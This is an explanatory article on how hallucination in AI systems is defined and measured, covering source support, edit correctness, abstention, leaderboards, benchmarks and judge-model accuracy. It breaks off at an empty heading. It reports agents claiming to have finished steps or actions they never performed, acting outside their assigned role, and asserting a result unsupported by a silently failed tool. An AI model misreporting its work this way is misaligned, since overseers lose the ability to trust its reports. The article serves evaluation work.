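# Measuring hallucination in AI systems: source support, correct edits, abstention and errors in real work

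## What counts as a hallucination and what can be measured

A hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact even though it is false or the material the system was working from does not support it. The term applies mostly to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Either problem can occur without the other, so a published hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which one it measures.

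A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further to behave as an assistant (post-training). Nothing in this process makes the model look anything up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model well fitted to its training text will still produce some errors, even if the text contains none. The proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model can be used to sort statements by checking whether it gives each one a high enough probability, and its error rate in writing is at least roughly double its error rate in sorting. Birthdays and other arbitrary facts have no pattern to learn, so sorting them is hard. If 20% of the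 birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model answers from documents that software looks up for it. For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system of the kind now common in industry. Software cuts the documents into short passages and indexes them. For each question, a search step fetches the most similar passages, a second model reorders them and drops the least relevant, and the language model writes an answer from the rest. Any of these steps can go wrong. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage with the answer because the passage used "the country" and the search step needed "the Philippines".

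In tool use, the model writes a command, such as a web search, a database query or an order to issue a refund. Other software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as text. The log of these commands and their results is the tool record, and evaluators can check an answer against it just as they can against a document.

### Three definitions

The oldest of the three definitions in use counts output as a hallucination if the source does not support it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this definition to machine translation, where researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries. A summary contains a hallucination if the input document does not support some part of it.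 Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count. The paper's annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries that systems of the time produced.

Some of that unsupported material was true. One summariser correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of such additions were wrong. However, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) report in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much of the unsupported content they examined was factual, and that it can give readers useful background. The share of additions that are true presumably depends on the summariser, since the pretrained models in the earlier study added more true material than the others. Neither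 result can be assumed to hold for current systems, but both studies had to treat support and truth as separate questions.

A claim has source support when the supplied document or tool output backs it. This is practical to check because the checker needs only that text. It suits summaries, customer service and medical records, where somebody has already decided which text is authoritative. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to cases with no document by treating the model's training data as the source. This is harder to apply because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. The benchmark uses Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it.

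Under the second definition, a hallucination is a false statement, which is closer to the everyday sense. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, quote Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response", and the AI developer Anthropic describes models "stating false information as if it were true" in its *Transparency Hub*. Readers usually want to know whether an answer is factually correct, and this definition covers errors in the source as well as errors in the answer. But checking factual correctness requires an authority outside the system, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. In practice, evaluators settle for a bounded, dated reference, such as one snapshot of Wikipedia.

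The third definition adds a condition about how the answer is expressed. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word for confident errors, so a suitably hedged wrong answer does not count. This definition is attractive because it singles out errors that give the reader no cue to check them. However, a system could score perfectly by hedging every answer. Yona and colleagues accept this and, because uniform hedging carries no information, ask that each hedge reflect how uncertain the model is about that particular answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found a definition of this type in only 35% of the papers they audited. NIST, the US standards institute, prefers the term "confabulation" and defines it as confidently stated false content, but also includes output that diverges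 from the user's input, which falls under the first definition. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, merges the first two definitions.

Liu and colleagues think the definitions differ only in choices that evaluators tend to leave unstated: what the reference is, how much of it the model can see, and which source prevails in a conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination if the passage prevails, but correct if the real world does. This diagnosis seems right, though the paper's own definition involves a further choice. It sorts claims into true, false and unknown relative to the reference, and counts only the false ones as hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues would also count many of the unknown ones.

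### One reply, counted several ways

For example, a shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days with a receipt and does not allow returns of sale items. A customer asks the shop's AI assistant about refunds. The reply contains four claims, where a claim is one factual statement small enough to check on its own.

| Claim in the reply | Does the policy support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
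| Customers have 30 days to ask for a refund | Yes | Yes |
| They need a receipt | Yes | Yes |
| The money arrives in five working days | No | Yes |
| Customers can return sale items | No | No |

Two of the four claims have source support, and three are true. The five-day claim is true of the shop's bank but does not appear in the policy. The last claim is false, and a customer who believes it will post back a sale item and get no refund.

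The reply's hallucination rate is therefore 50% by the standard of Maynez and colleagues and 25% if only false claims count. It is also 25% under the rule of Liu and colleagues with the policy as the reference, because the policy contradicts the fourth claim but neither supports nor contradicts the third. If the reply had worded the fourth claim as "sale items can probably go back, but check with the shop", it would have contained no confident errors instead of one. The rate also depends on how claims are divided. If "30 days with a receipt" is treated as a single claim, one claim out of three is supported.

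Now suppose that the shop shortened its refund period to 14 days last month and nobody replaced the document. The same reply still has source support for two of its four claims, but the first claim is now false, and only two of the four are true. Bang and colleagues describe a similar case in which training data takes the place of the document. A model whose data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which agrees with its data but became false after Paris 2024. They do not call this a hallucination, but they do use the word for a model that answers "Paris" when the document it was given puts the 2024 games on Mars. Some test sets create this conflict on purpose. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a study of hallucination detection, uses passages that contradict real-world knowledge, so the answer the source supports is false.

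Giving a system credit for repeating a false document is useful to the shop because it helps show where an error came from. An unsupported claim points to a fault in the assistant, while a supported but false claim points to an error in the policy, which whoever maintains the policy has to correct because work on the model won't fix it.

### Four quantities to count

The first quantity to measure is source support, and for systems that act, the sources include the tool record. If an assistant that can issue refunds writes that it has issued one, the claim is supported only if the log contains a successful refund call. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that reports clicking a "Submit" button on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and a cancel option, so the page alone is enough to show that the claim is false.

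Many systems also revise text, so evaluating them requires a measure of edit correctness, which is how well the changes fix what was wrong and preserve what was right. A good editor of the refund reply would correct the fourth claim and change nothing else. An editor that deleted everything the policy does not support would remove the third and fourth claims. Source support would rise to two out of two, but the customer would lose a true and useful sentence and still not know that sale items are excluded. A third editor might fix the sale-item claim but also change the correct "30 days" to "28 days". Measuring edits therefore takes at least two counts, one of errors fixed and one of correct claims damaged.

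Suppose the customer also asks whether the refund includes postage. The policy does not cover this, so the best reply is that the assistant does not know, which is called abstention. Leung and colleagues recorded a failure to abstain when they asked their system how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised no funds. The opposite failure is to decline a question that the policy does answer, and a score for abstention has to count both failures. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document of test results that accompanied the model, shows a typical trade-off. On factual questions answered without looking anything up, the model abstained less often than its predecessor and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower,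 but the difference was within the margin of error.

A downstream error is a mistake in the decision, document or action that results from using the output. If a hundred customers read the reply and four post back a parcel containing a sale item, there is one false claim but there are four downstream errors. If a shop assistant corrects the reply before anybody acts on it, there are no downstream errors. The out-of-date policy also causes downstream errors when customers turn up on day 20, and measuring source support alone would miss them. NIST considers the downstream scale and impact of confabulations difficult to estimate because the consequences vary so much. A partial substitute is to identify material hallucinations, which are unsupported or false statements that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The sale-item claim would qualify, but a slight mistake in the name of the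 shop's refund form probably would not.

### Risk scores and architectural claims

Counting any of these takes labour, so people often offer something easier to produce instead. One substitute is a risk score, a prediction of how likely an output is to be wrong, made without checking it. A developer might compute one from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or by asking the model the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree.

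Such a score can be accurate on average and still fail to locate the error. Suppose a score gives each claim in the refund reply a 25% chance of being false, and one claim in four is false. The score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that predicted and observed rates agree, but it does not help anyone decide which claim to remove. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. They also simulated a more realistic score, well calibrated and moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Using it to cut errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Testing a score requires comparing it with errors identified in some other way. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, a 2026 comparison, uses human annotations of which words in an answer are hallucinated.

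The other substitute is the architectural claim, where someone asserts that a system is reliable because of its components, without counting its errors. An example is "Our assistant answers from your own policy documents, so it does not make things up", but an assistant of exactly that design could have written the refund reply. Advice to developers can be similar. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends giving the model explicit permission to say that it does not know, and adds that this "can drastically reduce false information". That may well be true, but a shop that took the advice would still have to measure how much false information remained.

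There is still a serious case for judging designs. An engineer can inspect a design before any error occurs, whereas errors can be counted only after they have happened, either in testing or with customers. Counts are also weak evidence about rare errors. A system that makes a mistake in 3% of its replies has almost a 5% chance of getting through a test of 100 replies without one. Some designs also rule out certain errors altogether. Kalai and colleagues note that a model makes no errors if it always outputs "I don't know" or if it only repeats passages from an error-free text. The shop could similarly use an assistant that can only display sentences from the policy word for word. That assistant could never tell a customer that sale items are returnable, and no finite test of a system that writes freely would give the same assurance.

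That assurance covers only the errors the design rules out. The copying assistant would still display "30 days" after the change to 14, and it could not tell the customer when the money will arrive. Most RAG systems retrieve passages and then write new sentences instead of copying. Liu and colleagues accept that retrieval substantially reduces hallucinations, but they observe that a model can misread even perfectly retrieved text. Leung and colleagues built a system with both a search step and a reranking step. When they asked it to summarise a patient's medical history from hospital records, it reported Parkinson's disease, which was not in the retrieved passages.

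## Checking claims against documents and tool records

To find an invented diagnosis in a patient summary, someone has to compare the summary with the records it was based on. Claim-level checking uses this kind of comparison to measure source support. An evaluator breaks the answer into claims, looks for each one in the source, labels it, and counts the labels.

### From an answer to a list of labels

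Most current methods descend from FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a biography into short facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. RAGAS, published the same year, applies the idea to RAG. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) describes RAGAS as breaking the answer into claims, having a language model judge each one against the retrieved passages, and scoring the answer by the fraction that the passages support. SAFE, from 2024, looks for evidence with Google searches. FActScore and SAFE check claims against sources outside the system, so they come closer than RAGAS to measuring factual correctness.

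Splitting a report into claims can remove a doubtful claim before it is checked. Kamelhar (2026) describes *GSAR*, a method for checking reports that AI agents write about computer failures, and gives the example of a report that a processor was more than 95% busy and that this "likely caused the downstream latency spike". If the splitter turns this into one claim about the busy processor and another about the delay, the monitoring data support both, but the doubtful claim that one caused the other is never checked. Simple splitting rules can also lose claims. In an experiment on detecting hallucinations, Shen treated each sentence as a claim and discarded sentences of ten tokens or fewer. That rule would discard "Customers can return sale items", the one harmful claim in the refund reply.

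Each claim then has to make sense on its own, so "They need a receipt" becomes "Customers need a receipt to get a refund from this shop". SAFE made this rewriting a separate step. It matters most when the source covers many similar things. For example, nobody can check a claim about "the second lease" against a folder of sixty leases without first working out which lease it refers to. A wrong guess produces a clear claim that wasn't in the answer.

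A checker can read all of a one-page source, but it has to search a large collection, and if the search misses the right passage, a supported claim will look unsupported. The evaluator also has to choose whether to check claims against the passages that the system retrieved or the whole collection. Suppose a shop's assistant says that refunds take five working days, and the retrieved passages do not mention this but another document in the shop's files does. The claim will fail if it is checked against only the retrieved passages, even though the files support it. The passages are the right reference for judging how the model uses what it receives, while the files are better for judging whether the shop can rely on the reply.

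The checker then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The refund reply contains all three kinds. A document can support a claim by inference, as when a lease's start and end dates support a claim about its length. Borderline cases are common, and having a written rule for them matters more than having a careful checker. People can do the labelling, but most large evaluations use a language model, which also makes mistakes.

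### Turning labels into rates

The usual summary is the share of supported claims:

claim support rate = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims

A second rate uses whole answers:

answer error rate = answers with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all answers

A system's claim error rate and answer error rate can differ widely. Suppose 2% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, meaning that one error in an answer doesn't change the chance of another. An answer with *n* claims then has no unsupported claims with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the answer error rate is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

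| Claims per answer | Claim support rate | Answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 10% |
| 20 | 98% | 33% |
| 50 | 98% | 64% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 98% support for a system that puts an unsupported claim in a third of its 20-claim answers.

Errors within an answer are probably not independent, because one missed passage can leave several claims unsupported. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. If the errors are independent, about 33 answers contain at least one. If they occur in groups of four, each in a different answer, only 10 do. The number could be as low as 2, if every claim in those answers is unsupported, or as high as 40, if each affected answer has one error. The claim support rate alone doesn't determine the answer error rate, so evaluators should publish both, along with the typical number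 of claims per answer.

Evaluators must also choose whether to pool all the claims or average the scores of the answers. If one answer makes a single unsupported claim and another makes 19 supported ones, pooling gives 95% support and averaging gives 50%. Padding can raise the score under either method. Adding six claims copied from the policy to the refund reply would raise its support from two claims in four to eight in ten, but the customer would still post back the sale item.

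Systems that cite their sources need two more measures:

citation recall = claims that their own citations support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support the claim they are attached to ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and attaches one citation to each of eight. Six of the citations support their claims, so citation precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and citation recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the collection contains support for all ten claims, the claim support rate is still 100% and the problem is in the citations. Reports need to give both citation measures because a system can easily raise one without improving the other. A system that cites one source correctly and leaves the other nine claims uncited has 100% precision but 10% recall. Attaching every document to every claim raises recall but makes the citations useless to a reader.

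Some claims need two sources. For example, a claim that one shop's refund period is longer than another's needs both shops' policies to support it. Evaluators usually judge the citations together when measuring recall, so that such claims aren't marked as unsupported. For precision, they need a rule about sources that supply only part of the support.

### Human labels and public leaderboards

People can also mark the words in an answer that the source does not support, instead of splitting the answer into claims. RAGTruth, a widely used dataset, contains 17,790 responses labelled this way. Six language models wrote them while answering questions, summarising, or turning structured data into text. According to Shen, the labels classify each marked span as either a conflict with the source or "baseless" information that the source lacks, and as either evident or subtle. Marking spans avoids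 the trouble with splitting and shows developers exactly where the problem is. It does not give a claim support rate, because nobody has counted the supported claims.

Shen used the 5,767 question-answering responses and counted a response as hallucinated if it had at least one marked span. The overall rate was 29.6%, ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. These models are several generations old, and the dataset remains useful mainly as a set of human labels for testing other methods.

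Shen tested a shortcut that measures how similar each sentence is to the retrieved passages and treats similarity as support. The best version had an AUROC of 0.589, which is too weak for similarity to replace a check. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen clean one, and 0.5 is chance. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under laptop keys, got the maximum similarity score because its wording closely followed the passages. Shen also argues that for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B the measure tends to rank hallucinated answers as less suspect than clean ones. This claim is less secure, because the test portion has 146 GPT-4 answers and, at a hallucination rate of 4.4%, only about six of them would be hallucinated.

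Public leaderboards run a standard set of documents through many models and label the output automatically. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs one of the longest-running. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has tracked hallucination rates since 2023 with HHEM, a model trained to detect hallucinations. HHEM labels each summary as a whole, so its hallucination rate is the share of summaries labeled hallucinated, not the share of claims. Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which uses a language model as the judge and shows it hallucinations that people had marked in other models' responses to the same article. Vectara has also replaced the original leaderboard's documents with a larger and harder set, so a model's old and new rates there are not comparable.

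Google maintains another board, FACTS, with separate scores for answering from a supplied document (Grounding), from memory (Parametric) and with a search tool (Search). On the Grounding part, judge models first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the request, then accept a response only if the document supports all of it. These are some of the results in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), as of December 2025:

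| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT 5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |

The ranking is a year old and several of these models have successors, but it still gives a good reason to measure source support separately from factual correctness for every new model. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual correctness, both from memory and with search, but about five points worse on Grounding, which measures source support and where each score has a margin of error of about two points.

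The boards also report different failure rates for the same model. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a hallucination rate of 6.65%, while about 26% of its responses failed on FACTS Grounding. The boards use different documents, tasks and judges, and FACTS also fails answers that don't do what the user asked. A leaderboard rate is best used to compare models on one set of documents, and is a poor forecast of the rate on other documents.

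### When the source is a tool record

Checking an agent's claims against its tool record often comes down to comparing two values. The main failures call for different comparisons.

| Failure | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented call | The agent calls a tool that does not exist | Compare the name with the list of available tools |
| Wrong or invented argument | The user asks about Chiller 6 and the agent queries Chiller 9 | Trace each value back to the request or to an earlier result |
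| Misreported result | The agent finds 32°C and reports 52°C | Compare the value and unit in the answer with the log |
| Claim to have done what was not done | The reply says that a refund is on its way, but the log has no refund call | Look for a matching call that succeeded, then look up the refund itself |

Software catches most invented calls because a nonexistent tool returns an error. Wrong arguments are harder to catch because a call with a valid but incorrect name, such as "Chiller 9", will succeed. The checker may also have to do arithmetic, such as recomputing a reported average temperature from the readings. The log may not show whether an action succeeded. For example, it may show that the payment system accepted a refund request but not that the bank later rejected it, so the last check goes beyond the log.

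The chiller and temperature examples come from *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), which also describes a complete run in which a tool silently failed. A user asked whether there were anomalies in the water flow of Chiller 6 during one week in April 2020. One agent downloaded the sensor history and confirmed that it included the water flow. A second ran an anomaly detector, which returned no output. A third then answered, "Yes, anomalies were detected". Anyone who sees only the answer has no reason to doubt it. The claim may have been true, but nothing in the run supported it.

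Another difficulty is that reports mix what a tool returned with what the model inferred from it. Kamelhar wants the score to reflect this. A judge model sorts claims into four groups: grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and "complementary", the last for valid alternative views that do not conflict with the rest. Each claim also gets a weight for its type of evidence, high for a match with tool output and lower for an inference. If G, U, X and K are the total weights of the four groups in that order, the score is

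(G + K) ÷ (G + U + ρX + K)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much contradictions count.

Separating observation from inference is sensible, but this formula does it badly. If a report consists entirely of inferences and the judge accepts them all, the weights cancel and the score is a perfect 1. Weighting can even raise a score. For example, if a report has eight claims that tool output supports, with weight 1, and two unsupported inferences, with an illustrative weight of 0.5, the plain support rate is 80% but the weighted score is 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. And because ρ cannot exceed 1, a claim that contradicts the evidence never lowers the score more than a claim of the same type that goes beyond it. Kamelhar's tests used short claims with evidence from Wikipedia rather than tool records, and the weights made no detectable difference in a run of 50 claims. Publishing separate support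 rates for observations and inferences would keep the useful distinction without the formula.

### An audit of industrial workflows

Badave and colleagues applied checks of this kind to 225 complete runs of a multi-agent system at a simulated industrial site. Four specialist agents handled sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders, and another wrote the final response. Six model configurations worked on 42 tasks, such as finding anomalies or creating a work order. A language model judge and a human reviewer each assessed every run, recording whether it contained a hallucination and, if so, its type and location. The human review took 8 to 12 minutes per run.

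The reviewers found at least one hallucination in 153 of the 224 runs with a usable label, or 68.3%. The rate varied from 52.4% to 81.0% between models. A run could have several types, and almost half of the hallucinated runs did. The reviewers assigned 247 type labels in all:

| Type | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skips or invents a required step, or claims to have completed one | 38.5% |
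| Factual | Asserts something that the data contradict | 26.3% |
| Scope | Acts or makes claims outside the agent's role | 19.8% |
| Logical | Draws a conclusion that does not follow | 8.5% |
| Referential | Refers to an earlier result or object that does not exist | 6.9% |

The 68% figure is far higher than any on the leaderboards, but much of the gap comes from its broader definition of hallucination. It includes skipped steps, which don't necessarily involve a false statement, and scope violations, which can be correct statements made by the wrong agent. The instructions told reviewers not to count a failure as hallucination without clear evidence of fabrication, which should have excluded some of these cases. Only 65 of the 225 runs (29%) have the factual label, but some procedural cases also involve false statements, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished step. The share of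 runs with an unsupported or false statement is therefore probably between 29% and 68%, but it can't be determined more precisely from the published counts.

Many of the errors were also in places that a user would not see. Of the 179 errors that reviewers assigned to a part of the run, 70 were in actions, 58 in responses, 40 in the model's written reasoning and 11 in what the tools returned. An audit of final answers alone would have found far fewer errors. Those outside the responses still matter, because an error in an action can do more harm than one in a sentence.

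The labels have weaknesses too. Each run had one human reviewer, so there is no measure of how often two people agree. The paper's agreement figure, a Cohen's kappa of 0.456, compares the human with the judge model. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also calls the human review blind, but under the procedure it describes, each reviewer received a file that included the judge's verdict, with instructions to ignore it at first. If the verdict influenced any reviewers, it would have pulled their labels towards the judge's and inflated the agreement figure.

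Badave and colleagues put most weight on a finding about predicting hallucination. The simulation software attaches five yes-or-no flags to each run, and some of them track hallucination very well across the 213 runs with complete records.

| Flag | Hallucination rate if the flag is present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and justified reasoning | 9.1% | 94.3% |
| Result verified | 6.4% | 91.0% |
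| Task completed | 2.3% | 90.0% |
| Data retrieved accurately | 43.0% | 89.6% |
| Agents used in the right order | 43.7% | 86.6% |

The clarity flag alone has an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.689 for the best classifier trained on the runs. Badave and colleagues conclude that lightweight monitors based on such flags are the most practical way to catch hallucinations in real time.

That conclusion depends on the flags measuring something other than hallucination, and there is good reason to doubt that they do, because the definitions overlap. A run that claims success on an unfinished task counts as a procedural hallucination and also lacks the "task completed" flag. The paper explains a missing clarity flag as a lack of "clear, grounded reasoning", and ungrounded reasoning is most of what the reviewers were looking for. The size of the effect is also suspicious. The judge model, which was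 told to look for hallucinations, caught 92% of the runs that humans labelled as hallucinated but also flagged about half of the clean ones, for an AUROC of about 0.71. It would be odd for a clarity flag to match the human label so much better than a direct question about hallucination, unless the flag and the label rest on much the same judgement.

The abstract describes the flags as available while the agents are working, but according to the methods section, the software produces them at the end of the run, which is too late for a monitor to stop an agent. The flags could still help people choose which finished runs to read first. To show that the flags predict anything, someone would have to compute them from the early part of each run and have people who have not seen them check the later claims against the log.

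### Documents written from known answers

An evaluator who knows every fact in the source in advance needs neither a human reviewer nor a judge model. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER, a benchmark built this way. Software first fills a database with invented people, properties and amounts, then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear across the documents in consistent roles. The questions also come from the database, so each has a known answer and a program can mark the responses. If the documents leak into a model's training data, the software can generate new ones.

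Some questions ask for facts that the documents contain, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Others ask about a tenant who does not exist or a pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The only correct reply to these is that the answer is unknown or not applicable, so any specific answer is invented. Roig calls the error rate on this second kind of question fabrication. In a test of ten models on four question sets, each with 150 questions of each kind, DeepSeek V3.1 found existing facts almost as well as GLM 4.5, with 95.1% correct against 96.7%. But it fabricated answers to 17.3% of the questions about missing facts, compared with 2.1% for GLM 4.5. A benchmark with only the first kind of question would have rated the two models as nearly equal.

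RIKER also shows the risk of relying on small samples. In the main experiment, GLM 4.5 had a fabrication rate of exactly zero with documents totalling 32,000 tokens. That rate was based on only about eleven of the 110 questions, the ones about missing facts, each asked eight times. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used more questions and found rates of 1.6% to 1.9% for the same model at the same length, with the model set to give its most predictable output.

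That larger study covered 35 models with downloadable weights. The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model tested was above 10%. Part of this rise may come from a change in which models were tested, since only 11 of the 35 could take the test at 200,000 tokens and GLM 4.5 was not among them. But some individual models did get much worse. In the 2025 experiment, GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 10.2% to 22.9% and then to 78.6% as the documents grew.

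Automatic marking removes the judge's errors but leaves other noise. Roig ran one model on two servers of the same type with identical settings and got fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%, so a two-point difference between systems on a test like this may be noise. Another model fabricated 14.4% of the time on one kind of hardware and 6.4% on another. Roig suspects that different versions of the software that runs the model caused this gap.

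The fabrication rate also covers only trick questions, which ask about something missing from the documents. If 1% of a company's real questions are like this, a model that fabricates answers to 17% of them will give this kind of invented answer to about 0.2% of all questions. If 10% are, the figure is 1.7%. The benchmark doesn't measure how common such questions are in real use, and its template-written leases are tidier than most real files. Roig accepts the second limitation and presents good performance as necessary but not sufficient for real use. A system that cannot find a rent in a generated lease is unlikely to find one in a scanned contract with handwritten amendments.

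### What a support score leaves out

None of these rates penalises an answer for what it leaves out. If the refund assistant had said only that customers have 30 days and need a receipt, every claim would have had support, but a customer with a sale item would still have wasted money on postage. Similarly, an agent that made five calls, two of which failed, can report only the three successes and still be accurate in every claim. Measuring omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. The score introduced with SAFE approximates this list by setting a target number of supported facts and marking down answers that fall short, but it rewards length, and any supported fact counts towards the target. RIKER can measure omissions better because its database holds the complete list. When a question asks for all the tenants of one landlord, the program checks the answer against the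 full set of names. For ordinary documents, somebody has to write the list by hand.

A support score also doesn't measure whether the source is the right one to use. The out-of-date refund policy is one example, and retrieval can cause the same problem even when every document is correct. An assistant that fetches the lease for the flat next door can quote its rent accurately and score 100%. Similarly, the agent that queried Chiller 9 could accurately describe the wrong machine. Citations don't help much, because the wrong lease does support the quoted rent. The evaluator has to check separately that the source is current and covers what the user asked about.

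Most support scores count every claim equally. If a maintenance report makes 19 correct statements about sensor readings and falsely states that a safety valve has been tested, its support rate is 95%. Kamelhar's weights do not address this, because they depend on the type of evidence and not on the consequences of an error. Kamelhar's system sends a report onwards unchanged if it scores at least 0.80, so with equal weights the maintenance report would pass, and an engineer might open the untested valve.

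## How often automatic checkers are wrong

Most published hallucination rates, including those on the Vectara and FACTS leaderboards, count what an automatic checker flagged. Checkers sometimes miss hallucinations or flag answers that have none, and two checkers can report very different rates for the same answers, as the judge models did in one study of automatic repair. A checker's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean answers it passes. Measuring either requires a set of answers that people have already labelled.

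### True additions marked as hallucinations

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers. Three small language models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered the same 300 questions. The questions came from three public collections: trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has at least one short reference answer, such as "Melbourne" for the city on the River Yarra.

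A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail, and the annotator could look things up when the reference was not enough to decide. 45% of Llama's answers, 38% of Gemma's and 51% of Mistral's were hallucinations. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (Cohen's kappa 0.81).

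Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. A "support" prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and it ruled out outside knowledge. A "factual" prompt used the annotators' definition and stated that correct additional details are not hallucinations. Here are the errors of four judges on Mistral's answers, of which 147 were clean and 153 were not:

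| Judge | Support prompt: false alarms / misses | Factual prompt: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 0 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 / 2 | 32 / 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 / 18 | 24 / 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 / 43 | 2 / 117 |

Under the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all but three of the clean answers, which is close to what the prompt asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human labels much better, apparently because it applied the instruction less literally, though the study did not establish why the two models differ. With the better definition in the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B, the weakest judge, nearly stopped raising false alarms but missed three-quarters of the hallucinations.

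The factual prompt was longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a structured version of the support prompt and a short version of the factual one, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. The support prompts flagged 53% (short) and 64% (structured) of the clean answers. The factual prompts flagged only 12% and 11%, so the difference came from the definition rather than the prompt's length or structure.

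A further experiment tested whether true additions were causing the false alarms. It used the 140 answers that both annotators had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened each one to its core answer only by deleting words. People checked the results and threw out two that had lost the core answer. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the support prompt, flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went the other way. For example, GPT-5-mini flagged an answer that correctly named Melbourne and added that the city is the capital of Victoria, but it passed the shortened version.

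True additions therefore seem to explain more than half of these false alarms. They may also explain some of the rest, because people checked only whether the core answer remained, and some additions may have remained with it.

The same label would be right if the aim were to measure source support. A checker would then be right to flag the refund reply's claim about five working days, which is true but unsupported, because nobody responsible for the policy has vouched for it. A one-word reference answer, by contrast, is an answer key that isn't meant to contain everything a good reply might include. Valjakka and colleagues accept that source support is often the right target for RAG and summaries, but they object to benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness and use a support label instead.

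Cheaper automatic labels were less accurate, and they erred in opposite directions. A model trained to decide whether one text follows from another wrongly flagged 155 of Llama's 166 answers without hallucinations. ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with the reference, missed 83 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers, even with a threshold tuned on those answers. Researchers have tested several hallucination detectors against ROUGE-L labels, so the reported accuracy partly measures how well the detectors predict word overlap.

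With the factual prompt, the three best judges also disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers, from 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens to 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Many real replies are longer than 96 tokens.

### FaithJudge and its predecessor

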